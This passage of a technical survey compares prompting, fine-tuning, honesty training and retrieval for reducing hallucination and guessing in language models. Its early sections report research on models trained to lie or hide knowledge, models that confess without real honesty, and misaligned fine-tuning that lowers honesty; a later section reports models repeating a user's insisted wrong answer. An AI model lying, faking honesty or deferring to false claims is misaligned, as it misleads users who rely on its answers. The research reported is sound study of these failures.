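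In every setting but one, four attempts with the best honesty prompt were more likely to include an honest response than a single attempt by the fine-tuned model. An auditor who can check each claim may therefore not need the training. But repeated prompting doesn't help a user who sees only one answer, because nothing marks which of the four attempts is honest.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models whose ordinary training had led them to state falsehoods. They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models usually gave censored answers but sometimes told the truth. Across ten attempts per question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26% of the relevant facts before honesty training on unrelated subjects and 73% after it. No method removed all the false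 responses.

Some of this gain may have come from disrupting the censorship rather than teaching honesty. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, though less than the honesty data did. Examples of truthful answers in the prompt worked well, but so did examples of unrelated conversations.

### Does training teach only the manner of honesty?

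A model could learn to hedge, apologize and confess without connecting these behaviors to what it knows. Casademunt and colleagues saw this pattern when they prompted Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to say whether its last response contained false or biased statements. It confessed more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones, but a count of its confessions alone would have made it look honest.

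To rule this out, a held-out test would have to show that:

1. the gain appears on subjects and tasks unlike the training data;
2. separate evidence establishes what the model believes;
3. the model gives more correct information, or admits errors more often after false statements than after true ones;
4. the same amount of fine-tuning on unrelated data does not produce the gain.

For lies, Wang and colleagues come close. With training and a prompt, Claude's honesty on the harmful questions rose from zero to around 80%. An answer counted as honest only if Claude chose the correct option, so confessional language alone could not raise the score. The rate started at zero because the researchers had selected questions Claude got wrong, so almost any change to the model could have raised it. However, fine-tuning on code, instructions or web text had a clearly smaller effect across the five settings.

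The other settings are weaker evidence because some of the training data resembled MASK, and three of the models had been trained to lie or hide something. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, surveys seven families of such models and, for most families, finds only limited evidence that the models believe the opposite of what they say. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex.

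The best evidence on guesses is the Non-AmbigQA result, because that test mixes known and unknown questions. Yang and colleagues also found that Multisample declined 86% of questions about scientific papers the model could not have known, and only 9% of questions it probably could answer. But the two sets covered different material, so the model could have separated them by topic. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) reports that this kind of fine-tuning often generalized poorly in its experiments.

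These experiments don't test whether training against lies also reduces ordinary guessing. A direct test would apply the confession training to a model, then measure right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on a question set such as SimpleQA, with no pressure to deceive. Any improvement would have to hold when the models with and without the training answer the same share of questions.

Later training can also make a model less honest. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), adding 1% of misaligned examples to ordinary fine-tuning data lowered the honesty score of Qwen 2.5 7B by 25%. A developer who adapts an honest model to a new task would therefore need to repeat the honesty tests.

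## What does retrieval add, and where does it fail?

Retrieval gives a model facts it lacks, which neither an instruction nor training to abstain can do. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave four open models questions that each had answered wrongly from memory, in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* When the prompt included passages containing the answer, the models got between 73% and 96% of the questions right. But in a working system, the right passage often doesn't reach the model, and a related passage that lacks the answer can lead a model to guess when it would otherwise have declined to answer.

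### How retrieval works

The usual name for the method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A simple system works like this:

1. A developer splits a collection of documents into passages and builds a searchable index of them.
2. A user asks a question, and the system turns it into a search query.
3. The search ranks the passages, by shared words or by similarity of meaning, and returns the best few.
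4. The system puts those passages into the prompt, next to the question.
5. The model writes an answer.

A search agent is a model that writes its own search queries, looks at short previews of the results, opens the pages it chooses and searches again if necessary.

Like prompting, retrieval changes the model's input and not its weights. But it needs an index or a search tool, and someone has to keep the documents up to date. Some models also need training before they use retrieved passages well.

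### The same model with and without search

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives hallucination rates for the same models with web browsing off and on. On FActScore, which asks for biographies, OpenAI measured a rate of 3.7% for GPT-5 Thinking without browsing and 1.0% with it.

| Test | GPT-5 Thinking, no search | GPT-5 Thinking, search | o3, no search | o3, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
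| LongFact-Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Search reduced errors in every row, but the choice of model mattered more. The older o3 made more errors with search than GPT-5 Thinking made without it.

Retrieval leaves far more errors on harder questions. HalluHard starts with 950 questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and follows each with two more from a simulated user. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it.

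Measured hallucination rates depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search hallucinated in 38.2% of HalluHard cases. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate below 1% for the same model with browsing in each of five fields, including law and finance. OpenAI used prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, whereas HalluHard's questions are deliberately difficult, and the two tests also count errors differently.

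OpenAI's card for the newer GPT-6 Astra has no comparison of results with and without search, but it does include a test in which the search tool is unavailable and the model should say so. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

### Three sources of error

A wrong answer from a retrieval system can arise at three points, and each needs a different remedy.

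| What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Search misses the passage | The company's refund policy is in the index but not in the results | Improve the queries, index or ranking, and check that the model receives the text |
| The passages don't settle the question | They explain what a 404 error is but not how it got its name | Search for the missing fact, or decline |
| The answer departs from the passage | The passage gives the right date but the model repeats its earlier mistake | Ask for quotes, check the answer against the passage, or train or replace the model |

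When the answer is missing from the prompt, a model can't easily distinguish between a search that missed the right passage and a collection that doesn't contain the answer. A developer can find out which happened by checking whether any document in the collection answers the question.

Some errors start with the user's question or the document's language. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a summary of a February 2026 test that used BBC News reports in six languages, notes that a mistaken name in the question makes a correct answer harder to reach, and that a model may fail to extract facts from a document in a language it wasn't well trained in.

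### When search misses the passage

Finding more of the right documents doesn't necessarily produce more right answers. Pagadala and colleagues had two agents, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, search a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the share of documents containing the answer that the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than 5 points either way.

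One reason is that the agents often didn't open the page they needed. When the researchers placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, the agents opened a source that settled the question in only 36% to 46% of attempts. Putting the decisive passage in the prompt worked much better, raising accuracy over unaided search by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, although each agent faced only about 25 questions.

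In 19 of 51 attempts, Nemotron had the decisive passage from the start but kept searching until it reached the limit of 20 rounds, then returned no answer. A rule for when to stop searching might have fixed this, but better ranking would not have.

### When the passages don't settle the question

A passage can be highly relevant and still not answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question "What country does Ali live in?", because Paris could be the city in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

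This definition doesn't require anyone to know the true answer, so a system can check sufficiency while it is running. But a false passage can count as sufficient. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) includes an example passage that traces the name of the 404 error to a room at CERN. That passage would count as sufficient even if the story were a myth.

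To test whether a model could judge if a passage is sufficient to answer a question, human experts labeled 115 question-passage pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with them on 93%. The researchers then used it to label larger question sets. It rated the passages sufficient for 77% of the questions in FreshQA, where people had chosen the web pages, but for 45% in MuSiQue.

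The table shows how five models of 2024 responded to the 115 questions that the experts had labeled.

| Model | Sufficient (63 questions): right / declined / wrong | Insufficient (52 questions): right / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% / 11% / 3% | 10% / 54% / 37% |
| GPT-4o | 83% / 5% / 13% | 23% / 62% / 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% / 2% / 14% | 10% / 50% / 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78% / 5% / 18% | 8% / 73% / 19% |
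| Gemma 2 27B | 71% / 3% / 25% | 10% / 56% / 35% |

The two smaller models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemma, made the most errors when the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer the question. When the passages lacked that information, model size made no consistent difference. Flash, for example, gave wrong answers about half as often as the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, although with 52 questions each rate has a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points.

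These figures also suggest how much each model would gain from better search. Claude gave 21 wrong answers, 19 of them with insufficient passages. If every passage had been sufficient and Claude's error rate on sufficient passages had stayed the same, it would have given about four wrong answers. Under the same assumptions, GPT-4o's wrong answers would have fallen only from 16 to about 15, though it would have given many more right ones.

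Adding passages can also make a model less likely to decline to answer. In tests by Joren and colleagues, abstention fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Part of this fall is desirable, since many of the passages contained the answer. More worryingly, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without passages and 66.1% when the passages were insufficient to answer the question. This comparison probably overstates the harm, because the first rate covers all the questions and the second covers only those with insufficient passages, which may be harder.

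A system that declined whenever the passages were insufficient would discard many right answers. On the larger question sets, leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient passages. Some of these answers came from what the model had learned in training, some combined that with partial information in the passage, and some were correct guesses on yes/no questions.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict which answers were most likely to be wrong, and withheld those. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of HotpotQA questions, the accuracy of those answers was more than 5 percentage points higher with this method than with confidence alone. Adding the label brought no improvement for Gemma on MuSiQue.

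Fine-tuning was less successful. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions with passages, after changing the answer to "I don't know" for 400 whose passages were insufficient. Wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%, and abstention fell from 12% to 2%. The other 1,600 examples kept their answers, and some of them probably had insufficient passages too, so the training may still have taught the model to guess. By contrast, the two-stage training in *Know the Unknown* greatly increased correct refusals in Llama 2.

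If a fact missing from the first search exists elsewhere, searching again is better than declining to answer. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* gives the example of a user who asks for the specifications of the server used in a project. The project documents contain only the server's ID, so the system has to look up that ID in a second database. Google is describing its own product, but the example shows why a single search can fail even when all the information is available.

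### Can a prompt confine answers to the documents?

To stop the model from adding unsupported claims from memory, developers often include an instruction such as "Answer only from the documents below. If they don't settle the question, say so." This also rules out correct answers that the model could have given from memory.

The rest of the prompt must allow the model to decline to answer. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, GPT-5.2 Thinking invented answers more often than earlier models. OpenAI traced this partly to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which the model followed instead of abstaining. A retrieval system that demands a date or a number in every reply could cause the same problem.

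Legal research companies once promised to confine their tools' answers to trusted sources. *Legal RAG Hallucinations* quotes Casetext's claim that controls required its CoCounsel tool to answer only from reliable data "or not to answer at all". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, the first preregistered audit of these tools, with a plan fixed in advance. The LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval.

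LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024) reports that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries correctly and hallucinated on 17%, while Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% correctly and hallucinated on 33%. One reason for Westlaw's higher hallucination rate was its longer answers.

The audit is now mainly of historical interest. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls it outdated and criticizes people who still cite it against current products. No comparable audit of the 2026 versions appears to be public. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The case shows that errors still occur, but it can't show how common they are.

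### Wording still matters when the model has documents

Documents don't remove the influence of what someone has already said in the conversation. Pagadala and colleagues inserted each model's own wrong answer into the conversation before the model's next reply. In one version, the assistant had stated the answer confidently. In another, the user wrote "I'm certain the answer is" followed by that answer, and asked the model to confirm it. They kept the passages the same and compared the replies with those in a conversation without the wrong answer.

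With passages that were on topic but lacked the answer, the two wordings had very different effects on abstention:

| Model | Change in abstention, confident assistant | Change in abstention, insisting user |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | −6.7 points | +41.3 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | −31.9 points | −1.5 points |

Nemotron almost never abstained under any wording.

The effect on gpt-oss was much smaller when the passages contained the answer. In that case, an insistent user raised its abstention rate from 0.4% to 8.3% and lowered its accuracy from 94.9% to 82.4%. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, mainly because it repeated the user's wrong answer. The right answer was already in its prompt, so better search could not have prevented these errors.

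Pagadala and colleagues caution that the rise of 41.3 points may not be due to pressure alone. The user's message also asked for confirmation, and a reply that the passages could not confirm the claim may have counted as an abstention. The speaker and the wording also changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Having the user state the same wrong answer just as firmly, but without asking for confirmation, would show how much of the rise came from the request.

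## Which approach does best when they are tested on the same model?

In the most useful comparison so far, training removed the most wrong answers, retrieval added the most right ones, and the two together did better than either alone. Wei and colleagues found that documents alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of right answers from 32% to 38% but left wrong answers at about 54%. With documents and reinforcement learning, the model got 44% right and 19% wrong. Prompts are harder to compare, because few studies test a good prompt against training.

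### What makes a contest fair?

A fair contest between a prompt and a training run needs four things:

1. Both methods start from the same base model and face the same questions.
2. Someone has tuned the prompt as carefully as the training run.
3. The score compares the methods at equal coverage, or at a stated cost per wrong answer.
4. Some of the test questions are unlike the training data.

The R-Tuning study falls short on the second point. In their main comparisons, Zhang and colleagues tested the trained model against ordinary fine-tuning and the original model, but did not tell the original model in a prompt that it could abstain, so a prompt might have produced part of the gain. The study does better on the fourth point because it includes tests on unfamiliar subjects. R-Tuning was better than ordinary fine-tuning at ranking right answers above wrong ones in all six tests on familiar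 subjects, but in only four of six on unfamiliar ones.

Some newer papers give prompting a fairer test. *GRACE* (2026) gives every method, trained or prompted, the same three worked examples, one of which shows a refusal. *RLPE* (2026) trains models to write prompts and compares them with well-resourced prompt optimizers. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites each prompt based on its failures, and the researchers keep the version that scores best on the full validation set.

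*GEPA* (2025) compares one of those optimizers directly with reinforcement learning. It reports that the tuned prompts outperformed GRPO on a two-step version of the fact-checking task HoVer, whether GRPO trained all the weights or only a LoRA adapter. A tuned prompt can therefore beat training on some tasks. But this test did not measure abstention, so it doesn't show that a tuned prompt would prevent as many hallucinations as training.

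### Can training teach a model to follow t?

Moon, whose small models mostly ignored the confidence threshold t stated in the prompt, also tested whether training could fix this. The main experiment used the final version of OLMo 3 7B:

1. Moon estimated the chance that each of the model's answers to 2,276 TriviaQA questions was right, using recalibrated P(True).
2. Each question appeared in four versions: with no rule, with an instruction never to abstain, with t = 0.5 and with t = 0.9.
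3. In the last two versions, the training target was the model's own answer if its estimated chance of being right exceeded t, and "I don't know" otherwise. In the first two, the target was always the answer.
4. Moon trained LoRA adapters on these targets, in three runs with different random seeds.

The key test compared the trained model with the untrained one under three kinds of prompt: the "I abstain" line, eight worked examples, and an instruction to state a confidence before deciding. It used t = 0.75, which did not appear in training. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 3, and an abstention earned 0.

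The trained model scored 0.002 points per question less than the best prompt, a difference far too small to show which is better. The trained model answered only about 1% of questions, and its average score of 0.004 was no clear improvement on never answering. The "I abstain" line had a similar weakness, since it made the untrained model decline 97% of questions.

An external cut-off on P(True), recalibrated on the training questions, scored higher, at 0.036, but it needed a fair number of labeled answers. On a closely related score, the cut-off did worse than never answering when Moon used 100 labels and better when Moon used 200.

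The table shows the share of questions answered at each value of t. It includes a second version of the training, which used four values of t (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9).

| Method | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.6 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at two values of t | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Trained at four values of t | 64% | 27% | 19% | 5% | 0.1% |
| External cut-off | 68% | 36% | 27% | 10% | 1% |

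The first trained model answered fewer questions at t = 0.3 than at t = 0.5, the opposite of what the rule requires. A second version, trained at four values of t, corrected this. The share of questions with inconsistent decisions across values of t fell from 14.6% to 0.1%. The model also scored better than never answering would at 0.4 and 0.6, values not used in training, but it still did not at 0.75. The improvement may not come entirely from the extra values of t, because the second version also had 50% more training examples and there was only one run of it.

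Both versions failed when the wording changed slightly. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question at t = 0.75, the first version went from answering 1% of questions to answering 93–94%, and the second version answered 93%. The untrained model changed similarly, from 38% to 97%, so the weakness existed before training and training did not remove it. When Moon restated the rule as point penalties, the first version answered 32% to 42% of questions and did not answer fewer as the penalty rose.

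Training worked better on Qwen2.5 7B. At t = 0.75, the trained model scored 0.088, compared with −0.054 for the untrained model under the same rule. That gap overstates training's advantage over prompting, because the "I abstain" line raises the untrained model's score to about 0.03. The result also comes from only one run and 500 questions.

Qwen may have done better because it got more of the usable training questions right, 68% compared with 53% for OLMo. At t = 0.9, the target was an answer for 29% of Qwen's training questions but only 3% of OLMo's, so OLMo's examples at that value trained it almost entirely to say "I don't know".

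Moon's experiment shows that a modest LoRA run may not teach a model to follow an unfamiliar t, but it doesn't show that training in general is no better than prompting. Learning to follow any t is harder than learning one fixed level of caution, which is all that R-Tuning or a three-way reward is meant to teach. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and co-authors in which models that were each trained for a single penalty did better than an external cut-off at high penalties.

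The training also did no visible harm. OLMo's accuracy did not fall when Moon forbade abstention, and its score on 200 school mathematics problems rose from 76% before training to 82.5% after.

### Training compared with an external cut-off

Moon's trained and prompted models answered different shares of the questions. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to abstain, then applied a confidence cut-off to the same models without that training. They set the cut-off so that both versions answered the same share of questions.

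The confidence score in the table comes from a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right. The last column shows results for models trained only to answer correctly, each with a new probe. Every figure is the share of wrong answers among the answers the models gave, averaged over the three models and three sets of factual questions.

| Abstention training | Trained to abstain | Untrained, with cut-off | Trained for accuracy, with cut-off |
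|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| Three-way reward | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, a newer reinforcement learning method | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Figures are comparable only within a row, because each training method led to a different coverage. R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a cut-off on a model with no extra training. The three-way reward did better than that cut-off, and a short calculation shows why. At coverage c, the share of wrong answers among those given is

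e/c − g − d × (1 − c)/c

Here e is the share of all questions that the starting model gets wrong, and d is the share of declined questions that it would have got wrong. The term g is the difference between the number of answers that training corrected and the number it made wrong, divided by the number of answers given.

In the first section's invented example, prompt B declined 100 of 200 questions, 85 of which the model would have got wrong. So e is 0.6, c is 0.5, d is 0.85 and g is zero, which gives 1.2 − 0.85 = 0.35, or 35% of its answers wrong. If training had also corrected ten of the remaining wrong answers, g would be 0.10 and the share would fall to 25%, even though the model declined the same questions.

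The model trained with the three-way reward had an average d of 84%. A cut-off on the untrained model's own answer probabilities reached 59%, but a cut-off on semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 85%. The trained model therefore chose which questions to decline about as well as a good external method. Its remaining advantage was better answers, with an average g of 5%.

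Wei and colleagues credit the three-way reward's success to the model recognizing the limits of its knowledge. They may be right, but a developer can get the same benefit from outside the model and then train the model purely for accuracy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend this combination, but its lead over the three-way reward is small. Across three versions of the reward, it won 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The whole lead comes from Qwen3 8B, and the combination did slightly worse on the other two models.

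A cut-off is also easier to adjust. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage was higher with a higher reward for abstaining, at 46% instead of 38%. These results conflict with the steady rise in abstention that Wei and colleagues found on CRAG with documents, and with *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the reward as a direct and effective control. The studies used different questions and settings, which may explain the disagreement, but a developer shouldn't rely on the reward without testing it.

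Changing the share of refusals in the training data can be just as unreliable. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), search agents fine-tuned on data with 10%, 20% or 30% refusals declined 11%, 13% and 11% of questions. Reinforcement learning with 30% unanswerable questions made an agent decline 52% of questions, but it was right on 59% of those it answered, the same as a fine-tuned agent that declined only 11%.

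### Training compared with retrieval

Wei and colleagues tested the same two models with and without documents, and with and without the three-way reward. The figures are averages over four sets of questions.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong | Accuracy on answered questions | Qwen 2.5 7B: right / wrong | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32% / 53% | 38% | 23% / 61% | 27% |
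| Documents | 38% / 54% | 41% | 39% / 47% | 45% |
| Three-way reward | 31% / 21% | 60% | 19% / 13% | 59% |
| Both | 44% / 19% | 70% | 38% / 15% | 72% |

Whether documents or training works better on its own depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, documents alone score higher when the penalty is below about 0.6 points for Qwen and below 0.2 for Llama. Above those values, training alone scores higher.

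Documents helped least with the multi-step questions in MuSiQue. They raised the untrained Llama's right answers from 10.5% to 12.5%, but its wrong answers rose from 65% to 73% because it declined fewer questions. After training with the three-way reward, documents raised right answers from 8% to 15% and left wrong answers at 16%. Training seems to have stopped the model from guessing more when it is given unhelpful passages.

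The comparison is not quite fair to the untrained models, which gave only one answer to each question. Wei and colleagues also had the untrained Llama answer CRAG questions several times and take a majority vote. With more attempts, it made fewer errors and got more questions right. A more complete test would give this method the same access to documents and compare all the results at equal coverage.

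Training can also teach a model to use documents better. *FedRAG* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised one retrieval system's average score on a set of factual questions from 22.0 to 30.5. But it ran the test only twice, and the system without fine-tuning scored 17 in one run and 27 in the other.

### Training in the effect of a prompt

A developer doesn't always have to choose between a prompt and training. Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with it:

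1. The developer gives the model a prompt, such as an instruction to abstain when unsure, and records its responses to many questions.
2. The developer removes the prompt and trains the model to give the same responses with the same probabilities.

A common loss for the second step is the sum, over possible responses y, of

P(y) × log[P(y)/Q(y)]

P is the probability of a response with the prompt, and Q is the probability of the same response without it. Suppose that, with the prompt, the model answers "I don't know" 70% of the time and guesses a date the other 30%. Without it, the figures are 10% and 90%. The loss is 0.7 × log 7 + 0.3 × log(1/3), or about 1.03. It falls to zero when the model also answers "I don't know" 70% of the time without the prompt.

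Context distillation needs no correct answers, so its training data is easy to produce, but without them the method can't separate sensible refusals from mistaken ones. If a prompt makes a model decline nearly every question, the distilled model will learn to do the same. A developer can therefore expect roughly the prompt's result at best, and the main gain is that the model no longer needs the prompt. Researchers at Anthropic tried the method on models of several sizes in 2021.

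Moon's training was similar to context distillation, but it copied decisions from an external cut-off instead of a prompt. The brevity result therefore suggests that a habit trained by context distillation under one wording may also disappear under another.

### What does each approach cost?

A prompt costs almost nothing to write, but the developer pays for its tokens with every question. Training has the opposite pattern. If training costs F dollars, the prompt adds k tokens and each token costs p dollars, training becomes cheaper after

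F/(k × p) questions

*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that 100 steps of GRPO on Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, took about 20 hours of computing on A100 chips. If an A100 costs $2 an hour, the run costs $40. If input tokens cost $1 per million, a 40-token prompt that states the scoring rule adds $0.00004 per question, so training breaks even after a million questions. A service with a million users a day would reach that number almost immediately, but a law firm that asks 500 questions a day would need about five and a half years.

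Computing is often the smaller part of the cost. If labeling, testing and staff time add $10,000, the break-even point rises to about 250 million questions. A cheaper model, at $0.10 per million tokens, would multiply that number by ten, while a longer prompt, with eight worked examples of 50 tokens each, would divide it by ten. These figures also hold only if the prompt and the training work equally well, and the comparisons above show that this is rarely a safe assumption.

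LoRA lowers the cost of training. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), it cuts the number of weights to train by a factor of 100 to 1,000, with a small loss of quality.

The table compares the four approaches, using the evidence from this and earlier sections.

| | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Honesty training | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The input text | The weights | The weights | The input text, by adding documents |
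| Upfront cost | Minutes, or more with careful tuning | Labeled answers, computing and testing | Evidence of what the model believes, computing and testing | A search tool or an index that someone keeps up to date |
| Cost per question | About 5 to 40 tokens, or extra calls for self-checks | None, unless a second query measures confidence | None, unless the model writes a separate report | A search and the tokens in the passages |
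| Errors it can reach | Guesses and slips | Guesses, and some errors of recall | Known falsehoods, slips and some guesses | Facts that the model lacks or that have changed |
| Usual failure | The model declines too much or ignores t | The model declines questions it could answer, or learns to guess | Consistent errors remain | The search misses the right passage or returns a wrong one |
| Robustness to rewording | Weak: two paraphrases of one rule led Moon's models to decline 35% and 10% of questions | Uncertain: one line about brevity undid Moon's training | Uncertain: honesty carried over to some very different tasks, but few tests vary the wording | Partial: an insistent user can lead a model to reject a correct passage |

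## What is a size threshold, and why might one arise?

A size threshold is a model size below which a prompt has little or no effect and above which it has a clear one. A threshold could arise if a prompt relies on several abilities and small models lack one of them. But a prompt that fails on a small model doesn't prove that an ability is missing. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that a prompt that made GPT-4o abstain had little effect on Gemma 3 27B. They then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions when the prompt demanded complete certainty.

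### How a prompt's effect can change with size

Let N be a model's number of parameters. The prompt effect at that size is

E(N) = W₀(N) − W₁(N)

W₀ is the share of all questions the model gets wrong without the prompt, and W₁ is the share it gets wrong with the prompt. If W₀ is 50% and W₁ is 38%, E is 12 percentage points. A negative E means the model gets more questions wrong with the prompt than without it.

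Researchers usually plot size on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling covers the same distance. Four simple curves describe how E might change along it:

- **Linear in log N:** E = a + b × log N. Each doubling of size adds the same number of points.
- **Hinge:** E is zero up to a size M, then rises as b × log(N/M).
- **Step:** E is zero below M and jumps to a fixed value h above it.
- **Logistic:** E = h/(1 + (M/N)^s). This S-shaped curve rises from zero towards h and is halfway there at M. The number s sets its steepness.

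The table gives invented values of E, in percentage points, for five models, each with four times as many parameters as the one before. The final row shows an effect proportional to N.

| Curve | 1B | 4B | 16B | 64B | 256B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in log N | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Hinge at 16B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Step at 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Logistic, M = 32B, s = 0.4 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 13.9 |
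| Logistic, M = 32B, s = 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 18.8 | 20.0 |
| Proportional to N | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

The logistic curve is almost a straight line when s is 0.4 and almost a step when s is 4. A model must grow by a factor of 81^(1/s) to go from 10% to 90% of the full effect, which means tripling in size when s is 4 but growing about 59,000-fold when s is 0.4. Whether an effect has a threshold is therefore partly a matter of degree. Only the step has a true break, but a developer choosing between a 16B and a 64B model would make the same decision whether the effect followed the step or the steep logistic curve.

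The curve in the last row has no break either, but on a logarithmic horizontal axis it stays near zero and then rises steeply, much like a hinge. An effect can therefore look like a threshold simply because of the scale on that axis.

### Two meanings of "proportional"

The opposite of a threshold is often called a "proportional" effect, which can mean two different things. It can mean that E grows steadily with log size, as in the first row of the table. It can also mean that the prompt removes the same fraction r of the model's errors at every size:

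E(N) = r × W₀(N)

The drop in percentage points and the share of errors removed can move in opposite directions as models grow, because larger models usually make fewer errors to begin with. Suppose a prompt always removes a quarter of wrong answers. If the error rate without the prompt falls from 60% to 40% to 20% as models grow, E falls from 15 points to 10 to 5, even though the prompt removes the same share of errors at every size. If a prompt instead removed 10 points at every size, it would eliminate a sixth of the smallest model's errors and half of the largest model's. Readers can calculate both measures when a study reports W₀ and W₁.

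A model can also get a high E by declining everything. When Moon combined the rule for t = 0.75 with the "I abstain" line, wrong answers fell from about 53% of questions to under 2%. That is an E of more than 50 points in models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters, but the models also withheld most of their right answers. A curve for J, which measures how well a model chooses which questions to decline, could have a completely different shape from the curve for E.

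### Thresholds that have nothing to do with size

An experimenter can raise the stated confidence threshold, t, without changing the model.

A given model may also respond to an instruction only above some minimum strength. With the prompt that had worked on GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until t reached 80%, and only about 34% above that. Gemma had 27 billion parameters throughout, so this jump is not evidence about the effect of size.

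A size threshold is always specific to a particular prompt. How strong a prompt a model needs may depend on the model's size, which makes the effects of prompt strength and model size easy to confuse. For example, a 64B model might start to decline questions when told to "be careful", while a 4B model from the same family might do so only when the prompt states a penalty. An experiment with "be careful" would then show a size threshold between 4B and 64B, while an experiment with the penalty would show none.

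### Three abilities at once

For an instruction such as "Answer only if you are sure" to prevent a wrong answer, the model must do three things:

1. understand the instruction;
2. carry a usable signal that its answer is likely to be wrong;
3. let that signal govern its reply.

Goldberg's two conditions for obeying "do not hallucinate" and Moon's requirements for following t are based on much the same idea. The three abilities also suggest why a prompt's effect might rise steeply with model size.

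Suppose each ability holds with probability p on a question the model would otherwise get wrong, and the three are independent. All three then hold with probability p³, so the prompt prevents that share of errors. The table adds an invented error rate that falls as models improve.

| p | Share of errors prevented, p³ | Error rate without the prompt | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 80% | 2 points |
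| 0.5 | 0.13 | 60% | 8 points |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 40% | 14 points |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 20% | 15 points |

Raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 prevents another 10% of errors, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 prevents another 39%. The curve steepens but has no break. Someone who tested only the first and last models would see the prompt prevent 3% of errors in the first and 73% in the last, and might well conclude there was a threshold between them. Measured in percentage points, E levels off at the end because the best model makes few errors for the prompt to prevent.

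The steepening depends on the three abilities being independent. If they always held on the same questions, the prompt would prevent a share p of errors and the curve would not steepen. An ability that lags behind the others limits the whole effect. With values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the prompt prevents only 8% of errors, and raising the last value to 0.9 would bring that to 73%. A prompt effect could therefore have a genuine size threshold if one necessary ability developed over a narrow range of model sizes.

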